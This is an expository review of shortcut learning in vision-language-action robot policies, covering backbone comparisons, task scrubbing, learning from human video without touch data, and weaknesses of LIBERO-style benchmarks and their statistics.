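Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested whether the choice of backbone matters. They fine-tuned seven VLAs on the same LIBERO data, which showed each of two tasks from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The seven were π0, π0.5, SmolVLA and four modified versions of SmolVLA. One modified version kept the backbone but started with an untrained action expert. The others replaced the backbone with an earlier model from the same family, with PaliGemma (the backbone of π0), or with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers counted an attempt as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl position paired with the current viewpoint in training than to the one in the instruction.

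When the viewpoints differed most, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of swapped tests and π0.5 in all of them. SmolVLA, which has about a seventh as many parameters as π0, never did. Neither a backbone's size nor its benchmark scores reliably predicted how the policy would behave. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest average score on vision-language benchmarks, but the policy built on it often took the shortcut and seldom succeeded. Among the modified versions, the one with PaliGemma took the shortcut most often.

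SmolVLA usually avoided the shortcut but failed in some other way, succeeding in only 10% of swapped tests, compared with 62% of familiar ones. Results also varied between training runs. The version with an untrained action expert had an average shortcut rate of 17% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points, which implies that one run took the shortcut about half the time and the other two hardly ever did.

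The backbone is only part of the explanation. In a second simulated test, a robot had to place a block on its left or right, and during training the background colour matched the correct side. SmolVLA never followed the background, but a version with the same backbone and an untrained action expert always did, so SmolVLA's earlier training on robot data made the difference in this test. Such training is not enough on its own, since π0 and π0.5 had far more of it and still followed the background every time. SmolVLA also normally keeps its backbone fixed during fine-tuning, so it differs from the π models in several ways at once.

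### Action margin

Gerigk and colleagues wanted to estimate a policy's shortcut rate without running any rollouts. Their measure, the action margin, uses the numbers in the network's final layer from which it produces the movement:

$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Here x is a crossed input, such as the instruction for task A with the viewpoint of task B, and h(x) is the list of numbers the policy's final layer produces for it. c_task is the average list for the familiar pairing with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average for the familiar pairing with the same viewpoint. If these two averages are 10 units apart, and h(x) is 9 units from c_task and 3 from c_cue, the margin is (9 − 3)/10 = 0.6. A positive margin means the policy's internal state is closer to the average for the viewpoint,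 and a negative margin means it is closer to the average for the instruction.

The margin and the shortcut rate had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.83 across 21 combinations of seven policies and three sizes of viewpoint difference. Without ties, this would mean that the two measures put about 92% of pairs of combinations in the same order. Calculating the margin requires only the opening images of the recordings, so a developer could compare backbones without a robot, but would have to fine-tune each one first. Both tasks must be possible in the same scene, because otherwise a swapped instruction has no correct answer. The correlation was measured with one type of cue in one simulator, so it may be weaker elsewhere.

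The researchers also used the margin to trace the shortcut through the network. They blocked information from the images or the instruction from reaching the action calculation, one layer at a time, and measured how the margin changed. In all three policies they examined this way, including SmolVLA, the images pushed the early layers towards the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction then pushed the later layers back towards the task. In the other two policies, which were more prone to the shortcut, the instruction's effect was weak or in the wrong direction. All three policies therefore encoded the viewpoint but differed in how much it determined the movement.

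### Task scrubbing

To give the instruction more influence, Gerigk and colleagues add a small classifier during training. It receives the average of the image features before they enter the rest of the model, and it learns to predict which task the recording shows. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$$

where L_task is the classifier's error and w is its weight. The optimisation procedure adjusts the classifier to reduce this error. For the part of the network that produces the image features, it reverses the direction of the adjustment, so the features change in ways that make the task harder to predict. The classifier then adapts, the features change again, and the visual signs of the task never settle. Meanwhile, the instruction keeps identifying the task in the same way, so the policy comes to rely on it. The researchers call this task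 scrubbing.

The table gives average results before and after scrubbing, for the largest viewpoint difference. MiniVLA is the small VLA from the earlier shortcut experiments.

| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success with swapped viewpoints | Success with familiar viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with the earlier backbone | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
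| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs. In the third, the policy still relied on the shortcut most of the time. In the test with coloured backgrounds, scrubbing raised π0.5's success rate on swapped combinations from 0% to 39% but lowered it on familiar ones from 97% to 57%.

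The method also worked on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. In the demonstrations, the cup's colour and a towel in the background both matched the side where the cup went. In 40 trials where these cues were swapped, SmolVLA with the earlier backbone followed the cues every time before scrubbing and succeeded every time after it. Each result comes from a single training run.

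Task scrubbing stopped the policy from relying on the task information in its image features, but did not remove that information. A probe trained afterwards could still read the task from them. The researchers also tried penalising attention to the images. This raised their measure of language's share to over 90% in every policy they tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped tests and π0.5 in 79%. Attention to the instruction is therefore an unreliable sign of what controls the arm.

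To use task scrubbing, developers need to label the tasks but don't need to name the misleading cue. However, Gerigk and colleagues chose w separately for each policy and test, picking the value that gave the best results on swapped combinations. A developer who does not know about a shortcut cannot run that check. The experiments also involved only two tasks at a time. When a policy covers hundreds of tasks, the scene often gives legitimate clues about what to do, and scrubbing might weaken those too.

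### Video of people at work

Captioned web images mostly show scenes from an onlooker's position. *PhysBrain* (2025) describes this as a gap in what backbones learn, and reports that additional training on first-person human video leads to higher success rates with fewer robot examples. Such video can also teach movements directly, and it is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists EgoDex, with 829 hours from headsets that track 25 joints of both hands, and EgoVerse, with 1,362 hours from 2,087 people. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours, about twice as much as the robot data Physical Intelligence reported for π0.

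A video contains no motor commands, so software estimates the hand's position in each frame and converts the changes into movements a robot could make. This partly answers an objection from the roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. He said that pictures of people doing things do not provide the detailed motions, and that working out three-dimensional movement from flat images is very hard. The software's noisy estimates do describe the motion, but they do not measure how hard the fingers press.

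### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that this omission is decisive. Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoid robots on videos of people doing manual tasks. According to Brooks, such companies hope to repeat the success of end-to-end learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In end-to-end learning, a network learns from many examples how to turn input into output, without engineers writing rules for the steps in between.

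Brooks points out that the networks in these examples received structured input rather than raw signals. Speech systems typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measure the strength of different frequencies in each. Image networks receive pixels in a grid that preserves which pixels are next to each other, and the convolutional networks he describes detect the same pattern anywhere in the picture. Language models receive text split into pieces from a standard set, which has about 50,000 pieces for English, and represent each piece by numbers that reflect how people use it.

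Much of this processing builds on technologies for storing speech, pictures and writing and sending them to people, so engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal people need. According to Brooks, touch has no such history because nobody has developed a way to record it, transmit it and play it back to someone else.

He then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and sensors in the muscles respond to stretch and force. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic, she takes about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to take a match from the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn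 a match the right way round.

A video of the first attempt would show her movements but not the sensations that guided them, so Brooks concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks the companies are trying to learn the wrong thing. A typical robot policy turns current sensor readings directly into an action, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, although it may improve markedly.

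The comparison with speech, images and text is suggestive, but three successes with engineered inputs do not show that learning would fail without them. The match demonstration is not decisive either, because the woman did light the match, using her eyes, the remaining feeling in her hand and a lifetime of practice. Losing touch in her fingertips made her slow and unreliable.

### What robots have learned from human video

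Physical Intelligence has tested how much a robot can learn from video, which doesn't record touch. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of robot demonstrations and human video, treating people as another type of robot. The robot demonstrations covered a related task, and only the video showed the new element. For example, the robot data showed eggs being put into cartons, and the video showed people sorting them by colour. Each task had three to five hours of video.

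| New element, shown only in the video | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| A spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| A dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| New objects on a table to clear | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show success rates, the third a score for correctly placed objects, and the last the accuracy of sorting.

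The video helped only if the policy had first trained on varied robot data. It brought no benefit without robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of the full variety. Fragmentation may explain this. Human hands look different from robot grippers, so a network can learn to sort eggs when the images show hands and to place them anywhere when the images show grippers. Kareer and colleagues found that the network's internal representations of human and robot recordings were separate without robot pretraining and overlapped more as that pretraining became more varied.

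The improvements came from learning where to reach and what to do with each object, not how to grip it. The researchers had difficulty estimating how far open a human hand was, so the policy learned its gripper commands only from robot data.

Zheng and colleagues, at NVIDIA and two universities, did include finger movements. They pretrained a policy on human video, then fine-tuned it for a robot hand that can move in 22 independent ways. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe, most of them with 100 robot demonstrations. The policy's listed inputs were camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint state, with no touch sensing. Its average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. A policy can therefore make substantial progress without touch, even on tasks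 that people do partly by feel.

The error in predicting unseen human hand movements also fell steadily with more video:

$$L=0.024-0.003\ln D$$

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but L would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The researchers fitted the formula to five dataset sizes and do not extrapolate beyond them.

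Human video reduced the need for robot data but did not replace it. In another test, a policy went through an intermediate stage of training on 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings from similar scenes. It then trained on each task with 100 human demonstrations recorded in a matching setup and one robot demonstration for each object. The policy folded shirts in 88% of attempts and unscrewed bottle caps in 55%. Policies that skipped either the intermediate stage or the large video collection failed.

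When the researchers pretrained on wrist movements without finger movements, the policies often held tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Policies evidently learn some of what a good grip requires from finger positions. The developers of these policies ran all of these tests themselves, often with 10 or 20 attempts per task, so other groups still need to confirm the size of the gains.

### What a camera can reveal about force

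Suppose two people are filmed holding identical steel cups, one with a force of 2 newtons and the other with 10. Their fingers are in the same positions and the steel does not visibly bend, so the two videos look the same. No learning method can tell from these videos which grip is tighter, and more videos of this kind would not help. Other videos do contain clues about force. A tighter grip may dent a paper cup, and a camera can also show that a cup has slipped, or that it is full and probably needs a firmer grip.

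Robot demonstrations can contain information about force even without touch sensors. Many robot fingers move towards a commanded position and press against anything in the way. If the commanded position is 4 millimetres inside a cup's surface and the finger behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, it presses with 500 × 0.004 = 2 newtons. The recording contains both the commanded and actual positions, and the difference between them indicates the force, whereas a human video shows only where the finger stopped.

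Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Contact*, measured how much of the missing information vision can recover. They trained a network on first-person videos of people wearing pressure-sensing gloves to predict where a hand is touching something and how hard. For unfamiliar objects, the predicted and actual contact areas overlapped by 0.48 on average, where 1 is perfect. On a simulated robot hand, the overlap was only 0.008, and the network needed further training on about 70,000 images paired with the robot's true contact forces to reach 0.476.

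They then trained simulated robots on four tasks with reinforcement learning, using no touch data, predicted touch data or the simulator's true touch data. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the benefit of true touch data the robots also got from predicted data.

| Task | No touch | Predicted touch | True touch | Share of benefit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a pen cap | 0% | 1% | 95% | 1% |
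| Sliding a lever | 84% | 88.8% | 98.2% | 34% |
| Turning a bottle cap | 64.1% | 71% | 74.1% | 69% |
| Passing an object between hands | 29.3% | 33.1% | 49.1% | 19% |

Practice without touch was enough for the robot to slide the lever most of the time, but not to remove the pen cap. Touch predicted from images was almost useless for the pen cap too, and such a prediction cannot add information that the images lack. The inputs listed for the robots without touch do not include camera images, so some of the improvement in the other tasks may come from vision in general.

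With true touch, the robots learned by trial and error how to respond to contact, without any human recordings of force. A robot can therefore learn things that are missing from human video if it has suitable sensors and can practise. Without such sensors, it can still practise, but it cannot adjust its grip to differences that don't show up in its inputs, so it might, for example, learn to hold all steel cups firmly. Simulated forces are also cleaner than a real sensor's readings. Yang and colleagues also trained a policy with predicted touch for a real hand, but they report no success rates for it.

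Developers can also record touch directly. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove, about 10 centimetres from the person's hand. The person's fingers control the robot's fingers, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks considers this an advance on video alone, but still far from capturing everything people feel.

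### Claims for the newest policies

The broadest recent claims concern Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a policy with about 5 billion parameters that learned from robot demonstrations, human video, web data and attempts by earlier policies, including failures (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). A policy that only imitated this mixture would average good and bad behaviour, so the developers label recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. Some training examples also include a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. When the robot is running, the operator can request fast, high-quality performance without mistakes, and a separate image-generation model can supply the pictures.

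The company reports that π0.7 follows varied instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, and that it operates an espresso machine as well as more specialised policies do. In another test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry tasks. The company says it did this as well as expert human operators did when they first tried the task by controlling that robot.

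The T-shirt result is relevant to shortcuts because the training data never paired that task with that robot. A policy that had learned to associate folding with the appearance of particular robots should have failed. The company also reports that π0.7 can perform the new task of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person gives it step-by-step instructions. The developers can then use those instructions to train a second model that guides the robot without a person's help. In the air fryer task, the policy carries out familiar kinds of steps in a new order that a person first supplies.

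All of these results come from the company's own tests. Even if other tests confirm them, later fine-tuning can introduce new shortcuts. π0.5 had also worked in unfamiliar homes in its developers' tests, but after Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on two tasks, each shown from a different viewpoint, it performed the task associated with the viewpoint every time. A laboratory that fine-tunes a broadly trained policy on a small set of uniform demonstrations runs the same risk.

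## Testing which cues a robot policy follows

Developers usually check a fine-tuned policy by running it on familiar tasks and counting its successes. LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that most of them report, works this way. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmark's test tasks use the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as its training tasks, with only slight changes to the objects' starting positions. Two rules that produce the same actions in the training scenes will almost always do so in the test scenes too, so a policy earns about the same score whichever rule it has learned.

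### High scores without reading the instruction

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, tested how little a policy needs for a high score on LIBERO. They trained a network of 90 million parameters, about 1/80 the size of OpenVLA. Instead of an instruction, which it could not read, the network received the task's number and looked up a list of values it had learned for that number. It succeeded in 99%, 100%, 99% and 92% of attempts on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, compared with 85%, 88%, 79% and 54% for OpenVLA. They tuned the network separately for each group and reported the best of several saved versions, which slightly favours it. The result does not show that high-scoring policies ignore instructions, because a policy that reads them would score just as high.

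Removing the instruction from an ordinary VLA lowers success much more on some tasks than on others. Grant and colleagues gave an empty instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. Success fell from 99% to 96% on LIBERO-Object, a group of tasks in which the robot puts various groceries in a basket, and from 99% to 12% on LIBERO-Goal. Each scene in LIBERO-Object is used for only one task, so the image is enough to identify the task. The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so the policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

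### Building a crossed test

A crossed test combines factors in ways that training never did, so that the rules the robot might have learned predict different behaviour. Suppose a laboratory has trained a robot to pick up either a can of soup or a packet of butter. The developers list the factors in the recordings, such as the instruction, the position of each object, the camera, the lighting and the person steering. For each pair of factors, they then count the combinations that occur. They find that each instruction always came with its own arrangement of the objects. When the instruction named the soup, the soup was on the left and the butter was in front of the robot. When it named the butter, the butter was on the right and the soup was in front.

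At least three rules fit these recordings:

- Object rule: go to the object that the instruction names.
- Scene rule: go where the arm went in training for this arrangement, whatever the instruction.
- Place rule: go where the named object was in training, wherever it is now.

The developers now swap the pairings, which gives two new cells:

| | "Pick up the soup" | "Pick up the butter" |
|---|---|---|
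| **Soup on the left, butter in front** | Familiar; all three rules: left | Object rule: front; scene rule: left; place rule: right |
| **Butter on the right, soup in front** | Object rule: front; scene rule: right; place rule: left | Familiar; all three rules: right |

The policy has seen both arrangements and both instructions before, so an unfamiliar object or word cannot explain a failure. The layout matters because a policy that blended the scene rule and the place rule could reach the correct object by accident if the third place were halfway between left and right.

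The developers run several attempts in each of the four cells and record whether the task succeeds and where the gripper first closes. They record the gripper's position because a policy that follows the scene rule, one that follows the place rule, and one that goes to the right object but drops it would all score zero on success. In the swapped-viewpoint test from Kim and colleagues, for example, the ordinary policy never succeeded, and only the shortcut score showed that it was often doing the other task.

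The familiar cells serve as a control, because a policy that fails there too may not have learned the movements. A person should also steer the robot through the new cells to check that the tasks are possible. Even with these checks, a policy that follows the scene rule could be responding to any visible feature of the arrangement, and it would take further tests to identify which one.

### Where six policies reached

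*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on six policies in LIBERO-Object. The test kept each scene unchanged but requested a different object in it, using the instruction from that object's own training task. The table shows where the gripper first closed, over five pairs of scene and request.

| Policy | Attempts | Place for the scene's usual task | Named object's training place | Named object | Elsewhere |
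|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The gripper closed first on the named object in two of 1,000 attempts. The first three policies mostly followed the scene rule, and the other three followed the place rule, a difference that a success rate would not have shown.

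In a second test, the researchers kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. The five policies other than π0.5 closed the gripper at the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 attempts, and never on the object itself. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Both the scene rule and the place rule send the arm to the old place in this test, so the researchers needed the first test to tell them apart.

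The distance the object had moved also mattered. In LIBERO-Goal scenes where its old place was left empty, π0.5 reached first for the correct object in every attempt when the object had moved less than 20 cm, but in only 24% of attempts when it had moved more than 30 cm. Even at the short distances, π0.5 completed the task in fewer than half of the attempts. Choosing the right object and handling it are separate problems, and they may need different training data.

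### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two extensions of LIBERO from 2025 made tests with altered scenes common. One of them, LIBERO-PRO by Zhou and colleagues, changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The researchers tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 attempts per task. On the original benchmark, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in over 90% of attempts, and OpenVLA in about 77%. When the objects changed places in LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts. Changes to the wording or to the objects' appearance generally lowered success rates less.

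Zhou and colleagues also removed the target object from some scenes and replaced some instructions with random letters. The arm still made almost the same movement, and they concluded that the policies had memorised their training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to the benchmark, cautions that such results alone do not establish memorisation. The results are also harder to interpret than those of a crossed test, because no movement is correct when the soup is missing or the instruction is meaningless, so repeating the usual one is not clearly a mistake.

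Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of 10,030 altered tasks for *LIBERO-Plus*. They varied the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. The table gives success rates for four of the ten policies they tested. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | New viewpoint | New starting pose | New wording | New background | All changes |
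|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 1% | 4% | 23% | 35% | 16% |
| π0 | 94% | 14% | 6% | 59% | 81% | 54% |
| π0-FAST | 86% | 65% | 22% | 61% | 73% | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 56% | 32% | 80% | 93% | 70% |

OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions, which could mean that it understands language well or barely uses it. To find out, Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the goal to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task. The policy had coped with the rewording because it was ignoring the instruction.

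They used a similar method to explain why some policies tolerated new lighting. Blacking out both cameras reduced the success rate to almost zero, but with only the main camera blacked out, those policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts, so they were getting much of the information they needed from the wrist camera's close-up view.

### Results from 2026

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world-action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change, and 85.7% for π0.5. The world-action model scored highest, at 96%, on new starting poses, but the paper reports that new viewpoints and large rearrangements remain a problem.

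Small differences between such scores mean little. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5 on the same benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of the tasks, 1,506 in total, with one attempt at each. With that many attempts and a success rate of 85%, chance alone can shift the score by about 1.8 percentage points either way.

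A high score on LIBERO-Plus also does not rule out a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 86% of attempts with the altered layouts from LIBERO-Plus, but in only 17% when LIBERO-PRO moved the targets in LIBERO-Object. LIBERO-Plus adds unrelated objects or shifts the target, whereas LIBERO-PRO swaps the target with another object, so a different object sits where the target was in training. Averaged over three groups of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 32% of attempts, and the best method in the comparison succeeded in 46%.

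*LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds changes that happen while the robot is working, such as an object moving or a camera failing. Across 17 policies, the best average success rate was 71% with 22 kinds of change made beforehand and 82% with 20 kinds made during the attempt, each achieved by a different policy. Pausing the robot after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five policies and lowered it for the fifth. The gains may have occurred because some disturbances passed while the robot waited.

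Training on altered scenes also raises these scores. Fei and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO-Plus from 68% to 80% by adding over 20,000 recordings from altered LIBERO scenes to its training. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, 80 additional recordings raised π0.5's average success across five kinds of change from 48% to 70%, on tasks not in those recordings. With obstacles in the arm's path, success rose from 20% to 96%, but with camera changes it rose only from 8% to 21%. After such training, these kinds of change are no longer new to the policy, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle changes left out of the training.

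### Flaws in the benchmarks

A benchmark can contain an unintended shortcut. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* (Allada, Bhatia and colleagues) compared LIBERO's task files with the 50 starting states stored for each task. Every LIBERO-Object file allows the target object to start anywhere in a 5 by 5 cm square, but the stored positions span less than 2 cm, and in six of the ten tasks the target starts at the same point every time.

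Allada and colleagues built a controller that can exploit this flaw without observing the table. It looks up the average target position for each task number and sends the gripper there. On the soup task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts with the stored states, but in only 10 of 30 after the researchers spread the starting positions over the whole square. When given the true position, it succeeded in all 30 of the new attempts, so the new positions were not too hard to reach. The researchers made this comparison on only one task and did not show that any trained policy exploits the flaw.

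Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states for LIBERO and ran 10,000 attempts with each of three trained policies. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point, so these policies probably do not depend on the exact stored states, unless the new states had the same narrow spread as the stored ones. The stored tests in CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, always put the blocks in the same positions, although training had varied them. When the researchers varied the test positions within the training range, a policy called X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks in a chain of five, down from 4.17.

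Published scores can also be too close together to rank policies. Suppose policy A succeeds in 485 of 500 attempts (97%) and policy B in 490 of the same 500 (98%). If B succeeded wherever A did and in five more attempts, the standardised difference is about 5/√5 = 2.2, above the usual threshold of 1.64. If B succeeded in 15 attempts where A failed, but failed in 10 where A succeeded, the difference is 5/√25 = 1, which could easily be chance. The published averages would be the same in both cases. Jiang and colleagues calculated that only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO can be shown to be significant from the published averages. Developers could settle many of the other claims by publishing the result of every attempt.

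In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, each of five policies succeeded in about 70% or more of attempts with any one of four changes, but three combinations of these changes reduced every policy's success rate to between 9% and 13%. The policies may share a weakness, but such similar scores could also mean that the combinations make most of the tasks nearly impossible. A policy that always succeeded at one of the benchmark's eight test tasks and always failed at the other seven would score 12.5%. The human reviewers had checked the changes one at a time. Reporting results for each task and having a person attempt each combination would help to distinguish these explanations.

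### Real robots and simulators

Most of these tests run in simulation, where developers can run many attempts and repeat a scene exactly. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which tests policies with degraded, delayed or inconsistent camera images, used about 196,000 simulated attempts and 200 on a real arm. Crossed tests on real robots, such as the one that used a third object to bridge two viewpoints, have typically used a few dozen attempts. Some objects are hard to simulate. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) introduces a physical test device because, it argues, simulations of switches, wires and sliders have been too imprecise, too slow or both.

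Researchers could test how well a benchmark predicts real performance by training many policies on the same demonstrations and comparing their rankings in simulation with their rankings on representative real tasks. Jiang and colleagues consider this impractical because the field has not agreed on a set of real tasks and retraining every policy would cost too much.

A high score in simulation can mislead. SimplerEnv is a benchmark that imitates real robot setups, and developers often train on real recordings before testing in it. A high score then suggests that the policy can handle the differences between the real and simulated setups. X-VLA succeeded in 92 of 96 attempts. The researchers then trained a separate network of 22 million parameters for each task on 120 scripted demonstrations, recorded in simulation under conditions very close to the test. Together, these networks succeeded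 in 91 of 96 attempts. Without knowing the training data, nobody could tell from the scores which policy had transferred from real recordings to simulation.

A laboratory can still check a simulator for its own purposes by running the same crossed cells in simulation and on the robot, then comparing where the gripper closes. Comparing average success is not enough, because a simulator might rank policies correctly and still miss a shortcut based on a reflection it does not reproduce.

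Developers can also test policies in a learned simulator, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. They don't have to model every object by hand, and can create a new scene by editing the first image. However, the network learns from recordings, which may lack the same combinations as the policy's training data. If the gripper in the recordings always holds something after closing, the network may draw an object in a gripper that should be empty, and a policy that lifts without checking its grip would appear to succeed. Developers most need to check the predictions in the crossed cells, which the recordings cover least.

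### Too many combinations

Ten factors with two values each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At 20 attempts per combination and one minute per attempt, a complete test would take one robot 341 hours. An eleventh factor would double that, and most real factors, such as the position of a cup, have far more than two values.

Testing only pairs of factors takes far fewer scenes. Six are enough to include all four combinations of values for every pair among the ten factors. In the first scene, every factor has its first value. In the other five, each factor takes its second value in a different set of three scenes. There are ten such sets, one for each factor. Any two sets have at least one scene in common, and each contains a scene that the other lacks, so every combination occurs. But if the policy fails in one of the six scenes, the developers have to find out which factors caused the failure.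 The design can also miss a failure that requires three particular values together.

Testing changes one at a time does not reliably predict their combined effect. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of ordinary attempts, 76% with new lighting and 57% with a new viewpoint. If the two changes acted independently, it should succeed in 0.76 × 0.57/0.95, or about 46%, of attempts with both. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 attempts with OpenVLA-OFT for each change and each pair of changes, and found that the pairs consistently had lower success rates than this calculation would predict.

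### What a test without failures proves

Repeated attempts in one condition have a limit of their own. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent attempts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact bound is 13.9% after 20 attempts without a failure, 1.0% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a LIBERO-PRO protocol with 20 attempts per task, so a policy with a perfect result on one task could still fail once in every seven or eight attempts. Safety can require failure rates much lower than any of these bounds.

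The bound applies only if the attempts are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the lamp was on in all 300 attempts, the test didn't measure how the robot performs with the lamp off, and a policy that relies on the lamp might fail every time it is off. If the lamp is off in 5% of actual use, the overall failure rate could exceed 5% despite the 1% bound from the test. Fifty attempts with the soup at the same point also provide less evidence than fifty at varied points, because they show almost nothing about how the policy performs at other positions.

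### Searching for failures

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a policy fails in only one of the 1,024 combinations, 300 random attempts have about a 25% chance of including it. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next test. The developers specify which factors the search may vary and choose a measure of how close the policy came to failing, such as the distance between where the gripper closed and the named object. A program runs the policy in some varied scenes, picks new scenes similar to those with the worst results, and repeats.

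Suppose switching any of the ten factors to its second value moves the gripper a little further from the target, and the gripper misses only when all ten are switched. Without measurement noise, a search that switches one factor at a time and keeps every switch that increases the distance would find the failure in 11 attempts, including the starting scene. If the gripper instead stays on target until all ten factors are switched, the distance doesn't show which switches to keep, and the search does no better than random testing.

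When a search finds a failure, the developers should repeat the scene, since a policy that generates actions starting from random noise can fail once by chance. They can then change the factors back one at a time to see which ones matter, and use the results to design a crossed test or record new demonstrations.

The share of failures in a search does not estimate the failure rate in normal use, because the program selects difficult scenes. The 3/n bound requires independent samples from normal use, so even if a search finds no failures, the developers need a fresh set of random attempts to apply it. The search also varies only the factors that someone has listed. If the person recording the demonstrations always wore a blue sleeve for one task and nobody listed sleeve colour, the program will never test another colour.

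## Examining a policy's internals and tracing its behaviour to its data

Besides running behavioural tests, researchers can examine the numbers a policy computes while controlling the robot and the recordings it learned from. They read these numbers with linear probes and sparse autoencoders, and change the numbers to see whether the robot moves differently. They use data attribution to estimate which recordings produced a behaviour.

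### Linear probes

To build a probe, researchers run the policy on many inputs and save the activity of one layer each time. In the action expert of π0.5, this activity is a list h of 1,024 numbers. They label each list with a fact about the input, such as whether the instruction named the sponge or the cup, and fit a weighted sum:

$$s(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

The probe outputs "sponge" when s is positive and "cup" otherwise. Researchers have to measure its accuracy on inputs they did not use to fit it, because a probe with 1,024 weights and a constant can fit almost any set of 1,025 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

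A probe can also learn a shortcut. If the sponge was always on the left in the recordings, a probe for "sponge" may respond to position instead. Testing the probe on scenes with the positions swapped would reveal this.

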